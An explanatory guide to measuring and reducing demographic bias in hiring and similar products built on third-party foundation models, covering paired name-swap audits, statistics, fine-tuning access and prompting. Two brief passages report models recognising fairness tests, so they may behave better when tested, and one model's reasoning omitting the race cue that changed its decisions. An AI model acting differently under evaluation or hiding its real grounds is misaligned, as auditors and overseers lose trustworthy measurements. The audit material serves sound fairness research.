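# Reducing bias in third-party foundation models with balanced fine-tuning data

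## What a deployer inherits from someone else's model

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The organisation that trains it is the supplier, and the one that adapts it or uses it as is is the deployer. These are often different companies. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications will probably build on a language model from a large AI developer.

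Foundation models learn social patterns from their data, and some of those patterns do harm in a hiring tool or a clinic. A deployer that finds one in its product can seldom change the data that produced it, but it can often train the model a little further on examples chosen with sensitive attributes in mind. Sensitive attributes are characteristics, such as sex, race, age or dialect, by which people could face unfair treatment. Balanced data are examples whose mix has been changed so that a sensitive attribute no longer predicts the answer, or so that a scarce group appears more often.

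### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A foundation model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers and connected by links that each have a number called a weight. Training means feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and any pattern in the examples that helps reduce the error can end up in the weights, including patterns the developers would have removed if they had noticed them.

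Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as processing billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why most deployers start from someone else's model.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues the same procedure on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The job-application firm might use a few thousand past applications, each labeled "invite" or "reject" to show the answer the firm wants from the model. Suppliers also do a good deal of fine-tuning before release, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. The model has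 therefore usually been through several rounds of training before it reaches the deployer, and an inherited bias may come from any of them.

### Why the pretraining data stays out of sight

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 items that a company could disclose. Five of the items concern the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of domains, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether it is described well enough for someone else to reproduce it. The companies earned 15% of those points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. IBM earned all five, so the secrecy looks more like a choice than a technical necessity. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release their models' weights, but of the five items each disclosed only the size of the data.

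Commercial secrecy accounts for part of this. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and the AI company xAI sued to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), in the newsletter Popular AI, reports that xAI also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California argues that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

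Copyright lawsuits give suppliers another reason not to disclose their training data, as Wan and colleagues point out, and Anthropic has settled one for $1.5 billion. The summaries California has obtained so far contain little detail. In its few-paragraph *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI gives the quantity as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), names no dataset, and acknowledges that some of the material may be under copyright.

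Deployers in the European Union get a little more information. Suppliers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) tell the companies building on their models what types of data they used and broadly how they obtained it, such as by web crawling or from users. They disclose how they trained the model only to regulators, and only on request. A deployer may ask for further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the supplier should normally answer within 14 days, but trade secrets remain protected.

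Even with full access to the training data, few deployers could learn much from it, because there is so much of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It describes the mix of languages in one sentence and gives no breakdown of people by sex, race or age. OpenAI may well not have one, since web pages and photographs rarely come with such labels. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) faced the same lack of labels on a far smaller scale in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, where they had to rely on gendered words in captions to sort a public collection of photographs into those of men and those of women.

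### Three faults that go by the name of bias

Suppose a program that labels photographs of faces is trained on pictures in which the label "bags under the eyes" appears more often on women than on men. The program may learn to treat signs of being a woman as evidence of eye bags, and then report them on women who have none. Wang and Russakovsky use this example to illustrate a spurious correlation, a link between a label and a sensitive attribute that helps prediction on the training set but may not hold elsewhere.

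A model can also perform poorly for a group because its training data contains too few examples of that group, even if the model has learned no false association. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), cites language software that classifies African American English expressions such as "finna" (roughly, "about to") as non-English more often than their standard American equivalents. Models also do worse on languages and places that are scarce in the training data. Most images in COCO and ImageNet, two datasets widely used in research, come from the Global North, so a model trained on them may be worse at recognising kitchens or motorcycles from elsewhere.

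The remaining fault appears when a model writes freely. Yang and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes one sentence as "The man worked as a car salesman" and another as "The woman worked as a nurse". Neither sentence is an error, so the stereotype shows only when someone compares many outputs. The cause can be as simple as word frequency. In one collection of English and German texts, the masculine "der Ingenieur" was 75 times as common as the feminine "die Ingenieurin", and a translation program that learns from such texts may translate every engineer as a man.

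Data balancing applies directly to spurious correlations and scarce groups because both correspond to counts a deployer can make in its own data, namely how often the group and the label occur together and how many examples the group has. Stereotyped text is harder to address because free text has no column of labels to rebalance. A deployer can still use what Yang and colleagues describe as counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training example with the group cue changed, such as "he" to "she". But swapping words changes only the associations tied to those words, and a stereotype can also appear in the choice of adjectives or in who gives the orders in a story. Balancing is therefore an indirect remedy for generated text, and a deployer can tell whether it has worked only by checking the outputs.

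### Measuring a gap between groups

For a yes-or-no task, the deployer needs the model's answer, the right answer and the group for each person. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a screening tool has processed 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and a panel has separately judged which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and invited (true positives, TP) | 80 | 32 |
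| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 8 |
| Unqualified but invited (false positives, FP) | 10 | 16 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 90 | 144 |
| True positive rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 100 = 10% | 16 / 160 = 10% |
| Selection rate, (TP + FP) / all applicants | 90 / 200 = 45% | 48 / 200 = 24% |

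An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model makes a given kind of error. Here the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, so the gap is zero. The false negative rate, the share of qualified people the model turned away, is 20% in both groups, so that gap is also zero. The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so the gaps in these two rates are always the same size. The selection-rate gap is the difference in how often the model gives the favourable answer, here 45% minus 24%, or 21 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 24 / 45, or about 0.53.

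So the tool passes the test on error rates but does badly on selection rates. Qualified applicants are equally likely to be selected in either group, but Group B applicants overall are selected at little more than half the rate of Group A applicants.

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic, and better engineering would not remove it. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified. The selection rate is then TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the selection-rate gap comes to

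(TPR − FPR) × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>),

which in the table is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It vanishes only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, or if the tool invites the qualified and the unqualified at the same rate and is therefore useless. Forcing Group B's selection rate up to 45% would mean 90 invitations in a group with 40 qualified members. At least 50 of its 160 unqualified applicants would get one, a false positive rate of 31% or more against Group A's 10%.

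How much weight to give error rates or selection rates depends largely on how far one trusts the panel's ratings as the right answers. If the panel underrated applicants from Group B, equal error rates only show that the tool reproduces the panel's bias evenly. Selection rates don't depend on the panel's ratings, but without a measure of qualifications, a gap between groups could reflect either a biased tool or a real difference in qualifications.

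Researchers pick different measures too. Wang and Russakovsky report the gap in false positive rates between women and men. Yang and colleagues give a more general condition, under which a model *f* is fair to groups A and B if its outputs get the same average score for both:

E[S(f(X<sub>A</sub>))] = E[S(f(X<sub>B</sub>))].

X<sub>A</sub> stands for inputs that concern group A, and S is any rule that turns an output into a number. If S gives 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection, the average is the selection rate, and the tool in the table fails the condition. If S rates how hostile a passage is, the same condition covers generated text, which has no right answers to count. Yang and colleagues present this condition as one definition among several. A claim that a model is "fair" is hard to assess without knowing the measure and the groups compared.

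### Two meanings of "balanced"

A fine-tuning set can be balanced, in the sense of having equal numbers from each group, and still reward a model for using group membership. Suppose a set contains 1,000 past applications, 500 from each group. In Group A, 400 applications are labeled "invite" and 100 "reject", while in Group B, 100 are labeled "invite" and 400 "reject". Someone who guessed every label from the group alone would be right 800 times in 1,000.

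A set is balanced in the other sense when group and label are unrelated, so that "invite" makes up the same share of each group. Putting 250 applications in each of the four combinations achieves this and also keeps the groups equal in size. A set with 900 applications from Group A and 100 from Group B can achieve it too, if half of each group is labeled "invite". A model then can't use group membership to predict the label, but it has only 100 examples from Group B, which may be too few for it to handle that group well. Removing the link between group and label corrects a spurious correlation. A scarce group needs more examples, and making the groups equal in size is one way to provide them.

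Studies of balancing often measure the link between group and label with a correlation level, which is the share of examples with a given label that belong to one group. Wang and Russakovsky compute it as the number of women with an attribute divided by the number of women and men with that attribute. For "invite" and Group A, the set with the 400-to-100 split has a correlation level of 400 / 500, or 80%, and the set with 250 in each combination has 50%. The 900-to-100 set, in which group and label have no connection, has a level of 450 / 500, or 90%. The level that indicates no link is the group's share of the whole set, which is 50% only when the groups are the same size.

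The fine-tuning set a deployer can balance is tiny compared with the pretraining set it cannot see. Wang and Russakovsky ran some of their tests with 128 or 1,024 images, which they consider closer to the size of many real projects than the roughly 130,000 in the full collection they drew on. A supplier may have used more than a billion. It is hard to tell by intuition whether such a small set can correct what a model learned from such a large one. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the model can already detect a person's sex and use it as a cue from the first step. But fine-tuning also adjusts those weights to fit the new examples, and where sex no longer predicts the label, relying on it reduces accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky found that people often thought the answer was obvious but disagreed about what it was, and their own image experiments gave some support to each side.

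## Measuring the bias on your own task first

Before balancing fine-tuning data to reduce a bias, a deployer needs to know the direction of the bias. The deployer can measure this without seeing the supplier's training data, as long as it can send the model inputs and record the answers. In the usual method, a paired audit, the deployer gives the model two versions of the same case that differ only in a cue to a sensitive attribute, such as the applicant's name, and checks whether the answer changes. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair.

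Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now apply the same design to language models, in hiring and in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), for example, is a paired audit of medical decisions.

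Pairing also makes selection rates easier to interpret. Both groups submit the same applications, so a difference in qualifications can't explain a gap between their rates, and no panel has to decide who deserved an interview.

### Building and running the pairs

The audit should use the prompt that the finished product will send, with the same instructions, layout and form of answer. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert could change the direction of a racial bias. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about cultural fit led some to rate them lower. Other changes of wording seem to have little effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded the instruction to the model in two ways and found no detectable effect on how it rated Black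 and White applicants. Because it is hard to know in advance which words will matter, the simplest course is to test the prompt the product will use.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) offers a good template for the pairs. The researchers took about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four applicant profiles for each. They made two copies of every profile, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name, and kept education, work history, age and gender the same. This gave 24,024 pairs. In each request, they gave the model one advert and one profile, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers, to zero.

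It is easy to build a test that shows bias where there is none. In one side test, Vohra and Ravikiran rotated names through the applications on a schedule that happened to put Black names on weaker ones. Under the original instruction, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale, against 3.39 for those with White names. This looked like a racial penalty, but it disappeared when they compared ratings of the same applications. Testing every application once with a Black name and once with a White name prevents this problem, as does checking that the two groups' applications are equally strong before reading the results.

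Some answers will change by chance, because a model may not repeat itself even at a temperature of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under conditions where no true difference exists. A deployer can do something similar by sending a few hundred applications twice with the same name. If the answer changes for 2% of them, noise probably causes about 2% of the pairs in the real audit to differ too. If 6% of the audit pairs differ, noise would account for about a third of those differences.

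### Counting the answers that differ

Most pairs get the same answer for both profiles, so the selection-rate gap comes only from the rest. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named profile got a "yes", *c* is the number in which only the Black-named profile did, and *N* is the total number of pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*) / *N*. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs of the first kind and 443 of the second, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

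McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on paired data, shows whether such a gap could be luck. If the model had no overall leaning, each of the 1,396 differing pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin. That many tosses should give about 698 heads, and only one time in 20 would the count stray more than about 37 from that. The audit found 953. The test expresses this as a single number:

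χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value near 186 practically never.

The "− 1" in the formula is a continuity correction, a traditional adjustment for counts being whole numbers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios and advise against the correction because it makes the test miss real differences. The correction hardly matters with 1,396 differing pairs, but it can change the conclusion with 22. In one of their medical examples, 22 pairs split 16 to 6, and the *p*-value (the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance) was 0.033 without the correction and 0.055 with it. They recommend a variant called the mid-*p* test, which a deployer can calculate in Excel.

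McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and four pairs that share a job advert are not. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time using 6,006 adverts drawn at random from their own set, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, which serves as a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered data. If the product gives a score instead of a yes or no, a deployer can average the differences within pairs for each advert and treat each advert as one observation.

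### Newer models lean the other way

Gao and colleagues ran the same pairs through 14 models. The table shows seven of them. A positive gap means the model favoured White names over Black names, and a negative gap means the reverse.

| Model | Only the White-named profile got a yes | Only the Black-named profile got a yes | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) |
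| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favoured White names. Of the 13 models released from 2024 on, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

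The researchers suspect that the training suppliers do after pretraining caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they compared only finished models, and only one of those dates from 2023. For a deployer, the cause matters less than the direction of the bias. If a company builds on Llama-3.1-8B, assumes the model is biased against Black applicants, and adds extra invitations for them to its fine-tuning set, it would be increasing the model's existing bias in their favor.

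The two columns of counts show how often the answers differ within pairs, which the gap alone can hide. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in nearly 12% of pairs, split almost equally between the two directions. The gap between groups is therefore small, but an individual applicant may still have a real chance of losing an interview because of a name (or because of noise, which the null test helps to distinguish). Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs, but those differences clearly favored one group.

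Other audits have had mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* lists earlier audits in which Black women received the worst advice across 42 prompt templates, and in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names across 750,000 prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, and found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for multiple tests. The Black–White gap in their yes-or-no hiring task was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. These studies used different models, prompts and measures, so a deployer can't safely assume that any of their results apply to its own task.

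Gao and colleagues had their models answer in one word and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering, so their design leaves out things a real product would include. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, a small advantage for Black names in hiring ratings nearly vanished. That test was exploratory, but it is a good reason to audit with the reasoning setting the product will use.

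Names were also the only cue. They hint at class as well as race, and a real application contains many other signals. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and contact details from real résumés and had models score about 10,000 candidate-job pairs. GPT-4o scored 76.6% of Asian candidates above the cut-off, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, so the Native American selection rate was 0.77 times the Asian rate. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its own product came out best in the comparison. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in qualifications. Still, a name-swap audit could not have found it, because such an audit changes only the name on otherwise identical résumés. A deployer that has past applications with known outcomes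 should therefore compare error rates between groups on those too.

### How many pairs are enough

The answer depends on the smallest gap the deployer cares about and on how often the two answers in a pair differ. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, an online calculator, uses a formula from the statistician R. J. Connor:

*n* = [ (*z*<sub>1−α/2</sub> √*d* + *z*<sub>1−β</sub> √(*d* − *g*²)) / *g* ]².

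Here *n* is the number of pairs, *d* is the share of pairs in which the answers differ, and *g* is the gap. The first *z* sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The second *z* sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gap, and is 0.84 for 80%.

In the GPT-3.5-turbo audit about 6% of pairs differed. To detect a gap of one point at that rate, a deployer needs

*n* = [ (1.96 × 0.2449 + 0.84 × 0.2447) / 0.01 ]² ≈ 4,700 pairs.

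The smallest gap that an audit of 500 pairs can reliably detect is about 3 points, roughly the size of the largest racial gap among the 14 models. By the same formula, such an audit would have had a 50% chance of missing GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Share of pairs that differ | Pairs for a 1-point gap | Pairs for a 2-point gap | Pairs for a 3-point gap |
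|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,570 | 390 | impossible |
| 6% | 4,710 | 1,170 | 520 |
| 12% | 9,420 | 2,350 | 1,040 |

A 3-point gap is impossible in the first row because the gap can't be larger than the share of pairs that differ. That share isn't known in advance, so it makes sense to estimate it with a pilot of a few hundred pairs, then calculate how many the audit needs. The formula assumes independent pairs, so an audit that reuses each advert several times will usually need more pairs.

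An unpaired test would need far more applications. If a model invites about half of all applicants, finding a one-point gap between two separate sets of applications takes around 39,000 in each set, about eight times as many as a paired test needs. Pairing helps this much because the two copies of an application nearly always get the same answer. It helps less when paired results agree less often. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on shared questions and found that pairing reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15. Short answers are also cheap to collect. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, paid about $3 for 8,256 of them from eight models.

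An audit that finds no significant gap does not prove that no gap exists. To show that any gap is tolerably small, the deployer has to decide beforehand how large a gap it could tolerate, then check that the whole confidence interval (by convention, the 90% interval) lies within that limit. GPT-5.4-mini's race gap would pass with a limit of one point but fail with a limit of a quarter of a point.

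Planting a known bias in the data also helps test whether the audit can detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted difference of 0.50, but could not tell a planted 0.10 from zero. Their audit would probably have missed a real bias of that size in the same rankings.

### When candidates appear side by side

Some products show the model several candidates at once and ask it to choose between them or rank them. The order of the list can then also bias the result, because models tend to favor whoever comes first.

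In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) measured bias in six models using 697 scenarios, each involving two people with identical qualifications. The prompts stated each person's race, gender and other characteristics, and in hiring they told the model to select one candidate. The main runs always listed the candidate from the historically advantaged group first, and the researchers then repeated them all in the opposite order. They scored the direction of bias from +1, where every choice between the two goes to the advantaged candidate, to −1, where every choice goes to the other.

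In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 with the advantaged candidate first, which looks like ordinary discrimination. With the order reversed it scored −0.91. If the group effect and the position effect simply add up, then the first score is group plus position and the second is group minus position. The group effect is therefore the average of the two scores, and the position effect is half the difference between them:

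group = (0.68 + (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ −0.11

position = (0.68 − (−0.91)) / 2 ≈ +0.80.

The model strongly preferred the first name on the list and slightly preferred the disadvantaged candidate. A test in one order would have got the direction of the group preference wrong. In hiring, all six models favoured the first-listed candidate, with position effects from 0.42 to 0.80, and the disadvantaged candidate, with group effects from −0.11 to −0.58. The position effect never exceeded 0.20 in education, where most scenarios let the model admit both people, so it may arise when the model is forced to choose between equals.

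Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and models ranked identical applications as tied every time. When the applications differed in quality, the candidate listed first of four still gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking. That was roughly twice the largest demographic effect they found on the same measure, though the data were too noisy to be sure which was bigger.

A deployer whose product compares candidates should run every pair in both orders. If the winner changes when the order is reversed, the model chose based on position rather than on the candidate.

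Judging one application at a time avoids the problem and makes the audit harder for the model to spot. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models in an open question what each request had been for. The models described 89% of the requests showing the same application under four names as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the requests showing only one application. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. But if the real product ranks people side by side, the audit has to do so as well.

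### Why association tests are a poor substitute

Many published bias scores measure how strongly a model links a group with a trait, such as women with family or men with careers. They are convenient because they don't require building the real task, but they predict the model's behaviour on that task poorly.

The best-known early evidence comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) scores a word by its average similarity to one set of words, such as career words, minus its average similarity to another, such as family words. It then compares the scores of male and female words.

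The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some of the training sentences or by adjusting the finished embeddings. Each time, they measured both the WEAT score and the gap between groups on a real task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". The other was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no consistent relationship between the two measures. On the pronoun task, the measures rose together for one type of embedding but not the other. In hate-speech detection, they were usually unrelated and sometimes negatively related.

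Later work on embeddings has qualified this result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measures. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even where the correlation was high, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a noticeable gender gap on the pronoun task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a case in which an internal measure had correlated closely with task bias, and found that the correlation disappeared when the internal measure used a different dataset.

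The same mismatch appears in current language models, which are much more complex than embeddings of this kind. Abdullah X asked eight models to estimate, from a Chilean surname alone, how likely a person was to have attended a prestigious university or an elite type of school. The same models then scored applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames 62 percentage points more likely to have a high-status background than people with common ones, yet the surname made almost no difference to its decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations but the largest effect on decisions relative to the spread of its scores, and even that effect was small. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, which could be chance with so few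 models. A model can evidently associate a surname with status without using that association when the application contains better evidence.

Association tests can fail to identify the least biased model even for products that write text, where the association itself can be the harm. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with what seven models wrote when asked for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English lessons. The model that looked least biased on the short tests wrote the least biased text no more often than chance would predict.

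## Choosing a remedy by what the supplier lets you change

An audit shows the direction and rough size of a gap. A deployer's options for addressing the gap depend on how much of the model the deployer can access.

With the most restricted access, the deployer sends text and gets text back. It can change the prompt, include worked examples, or adjust what its own software does with the answers. Some suppliers also return embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an input, and the deployer can train its own small classifier on them. In hosted fine-tuning, the deployer uploads examples and the supplier or a cloud company trains the model on them. The deployer can then use the tuned model but never holds its weights. Open-weight models give the widest access, because anyone can download the weights, train them in any way, and read or alter the model's internal calculations while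 it runs.

At every level, the deployer can also pick a different model. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-120b are both open-weight, and they had very different results in Gao and colleagues' audit. Switching from one to the other may cost less than correcting the bias, though the new model needs its own audit.

### Hosted fine-tuning in December 2026

Hosted fine-tuning has become harder to get. OpenAI stopped taking new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from anyone. Tuned models run only until OpenAI retires their base model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down on 14 January 2027, so a deployer that tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the tuned model for eight days, unless it arranges dedicated capacity.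 OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano.

Microsoft hosts some of the same models and keeps them longer. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, tuned versions of GPT-4o can run until 31 March 2027, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run for a year after training on it ends. In June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the base GPT-4.1 model on 14 October. If it kept to that date, customers can no longer start new tuning jobs on it, but their existing tuned versions will last until October 2027. In May, Microsoft also offered GPT-5 tuning in private preview, but only reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grading program scores the model's outputs. A balanced set of labeled examples normally calls for supervised fine-tuning,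 in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, so a deployer should check which kind is available.

Google's ordinary developer interface has had no tunable model since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Its business platform, Vertex AI, still offers supervised tuning for the Gemini 2.5 models, though Google excludes tuning from its service guarantees. It is less clear whether all customers can tune newer models. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reports that Google's documentation now covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer who found only the 2.5 models on the tuning menu asked for special access to 3.1.

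Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers fine-tune Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama 3.1 through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024 and had the largest gender gap in Gao and colleagues' audit.

For a deployer starting now, open-weight models are therefore the most dependable choice, and all three cloud companies will tune them. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, several Qwen models, Llama 3.2 and some smaller DeepSeek models, and supervised tuning is one of the options. Google Cloud's *End-to-end guide* covers Gemma 4 31B. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a choice between full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights,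 and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. A deployer can also download the weights and train the model on its own machines, and then no supplier can switch it off.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting*, using four open-weight models and 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The grammar makes clear whom the pronoun refers to in half of the sentences, and the rest are ambiguous. The model had to choose one of the occupations or "Unknown". For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. The score is the average size of these differences, so zero means that the pronoun's gender had no effect.

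The table shows some of their results for Llama 3 8B.

| What the prompt contained | Bias score | Accuracy where the sentence settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 27.8 | 95% |
| A request to promote gender equality | 25.8 | 94% |
| A second prompt asking the model to remove bias from its answer | 29.6 | 94% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 90% |
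| Statements that reverse the stereotypes | 9.3 | 96% |
| 100 examples, balanced between stereotyped, reversed and open cases | 18.3 | 83% |

Most deployers would try a plain request. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the prompt "Please write a completion that promotes gender equality". It helped a little on sentences with no definite answer, lowering the bias score from 48.7 to 42.2, but made bias slightly worse on sentences with a definite answer, where the score rose from 7.3 to 9.5.

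Two of the other methods look much better, but neither transfers well to other models or to real products. The placeholder method barely changed the pattern of bias in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. Reversing the stereotypes means telling the model things like "most flutists are men", which few products could do, and the deployer has to know beforehand which way each bias runs. Reversal also overcorrected in Llama 3 8B, where many occupations began to lean the opposite way.

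The researchers' main claim concerns bias transfer, which means that a pretrained model's bias persists after someone adapts the model to a new task. They measured each model's bias on the 40 occupations both when it was predicting text and when it was answering questions, and the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. This is good evidence that the pattern of bias across occupations persists, but little evidence about whether the bias stays the same size. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be perfect. Llama 3 70B came fairly close to this, with its bias score falling from 22.0 to 9.9 despite a correlation of 0.94.

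Anti-bias instructions do better in simple hiring tests, which can mislead a deployer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to detailed fair-hiring principles. In a bare prompt, the instructions kept the race and gender gaps in interview decisions close to zero.

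They then kept the anti-bias instructions but added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap between Black and White candidates in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most newer models.

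The gaps stayed about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description. Having the commercial models reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender cue changed. Its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

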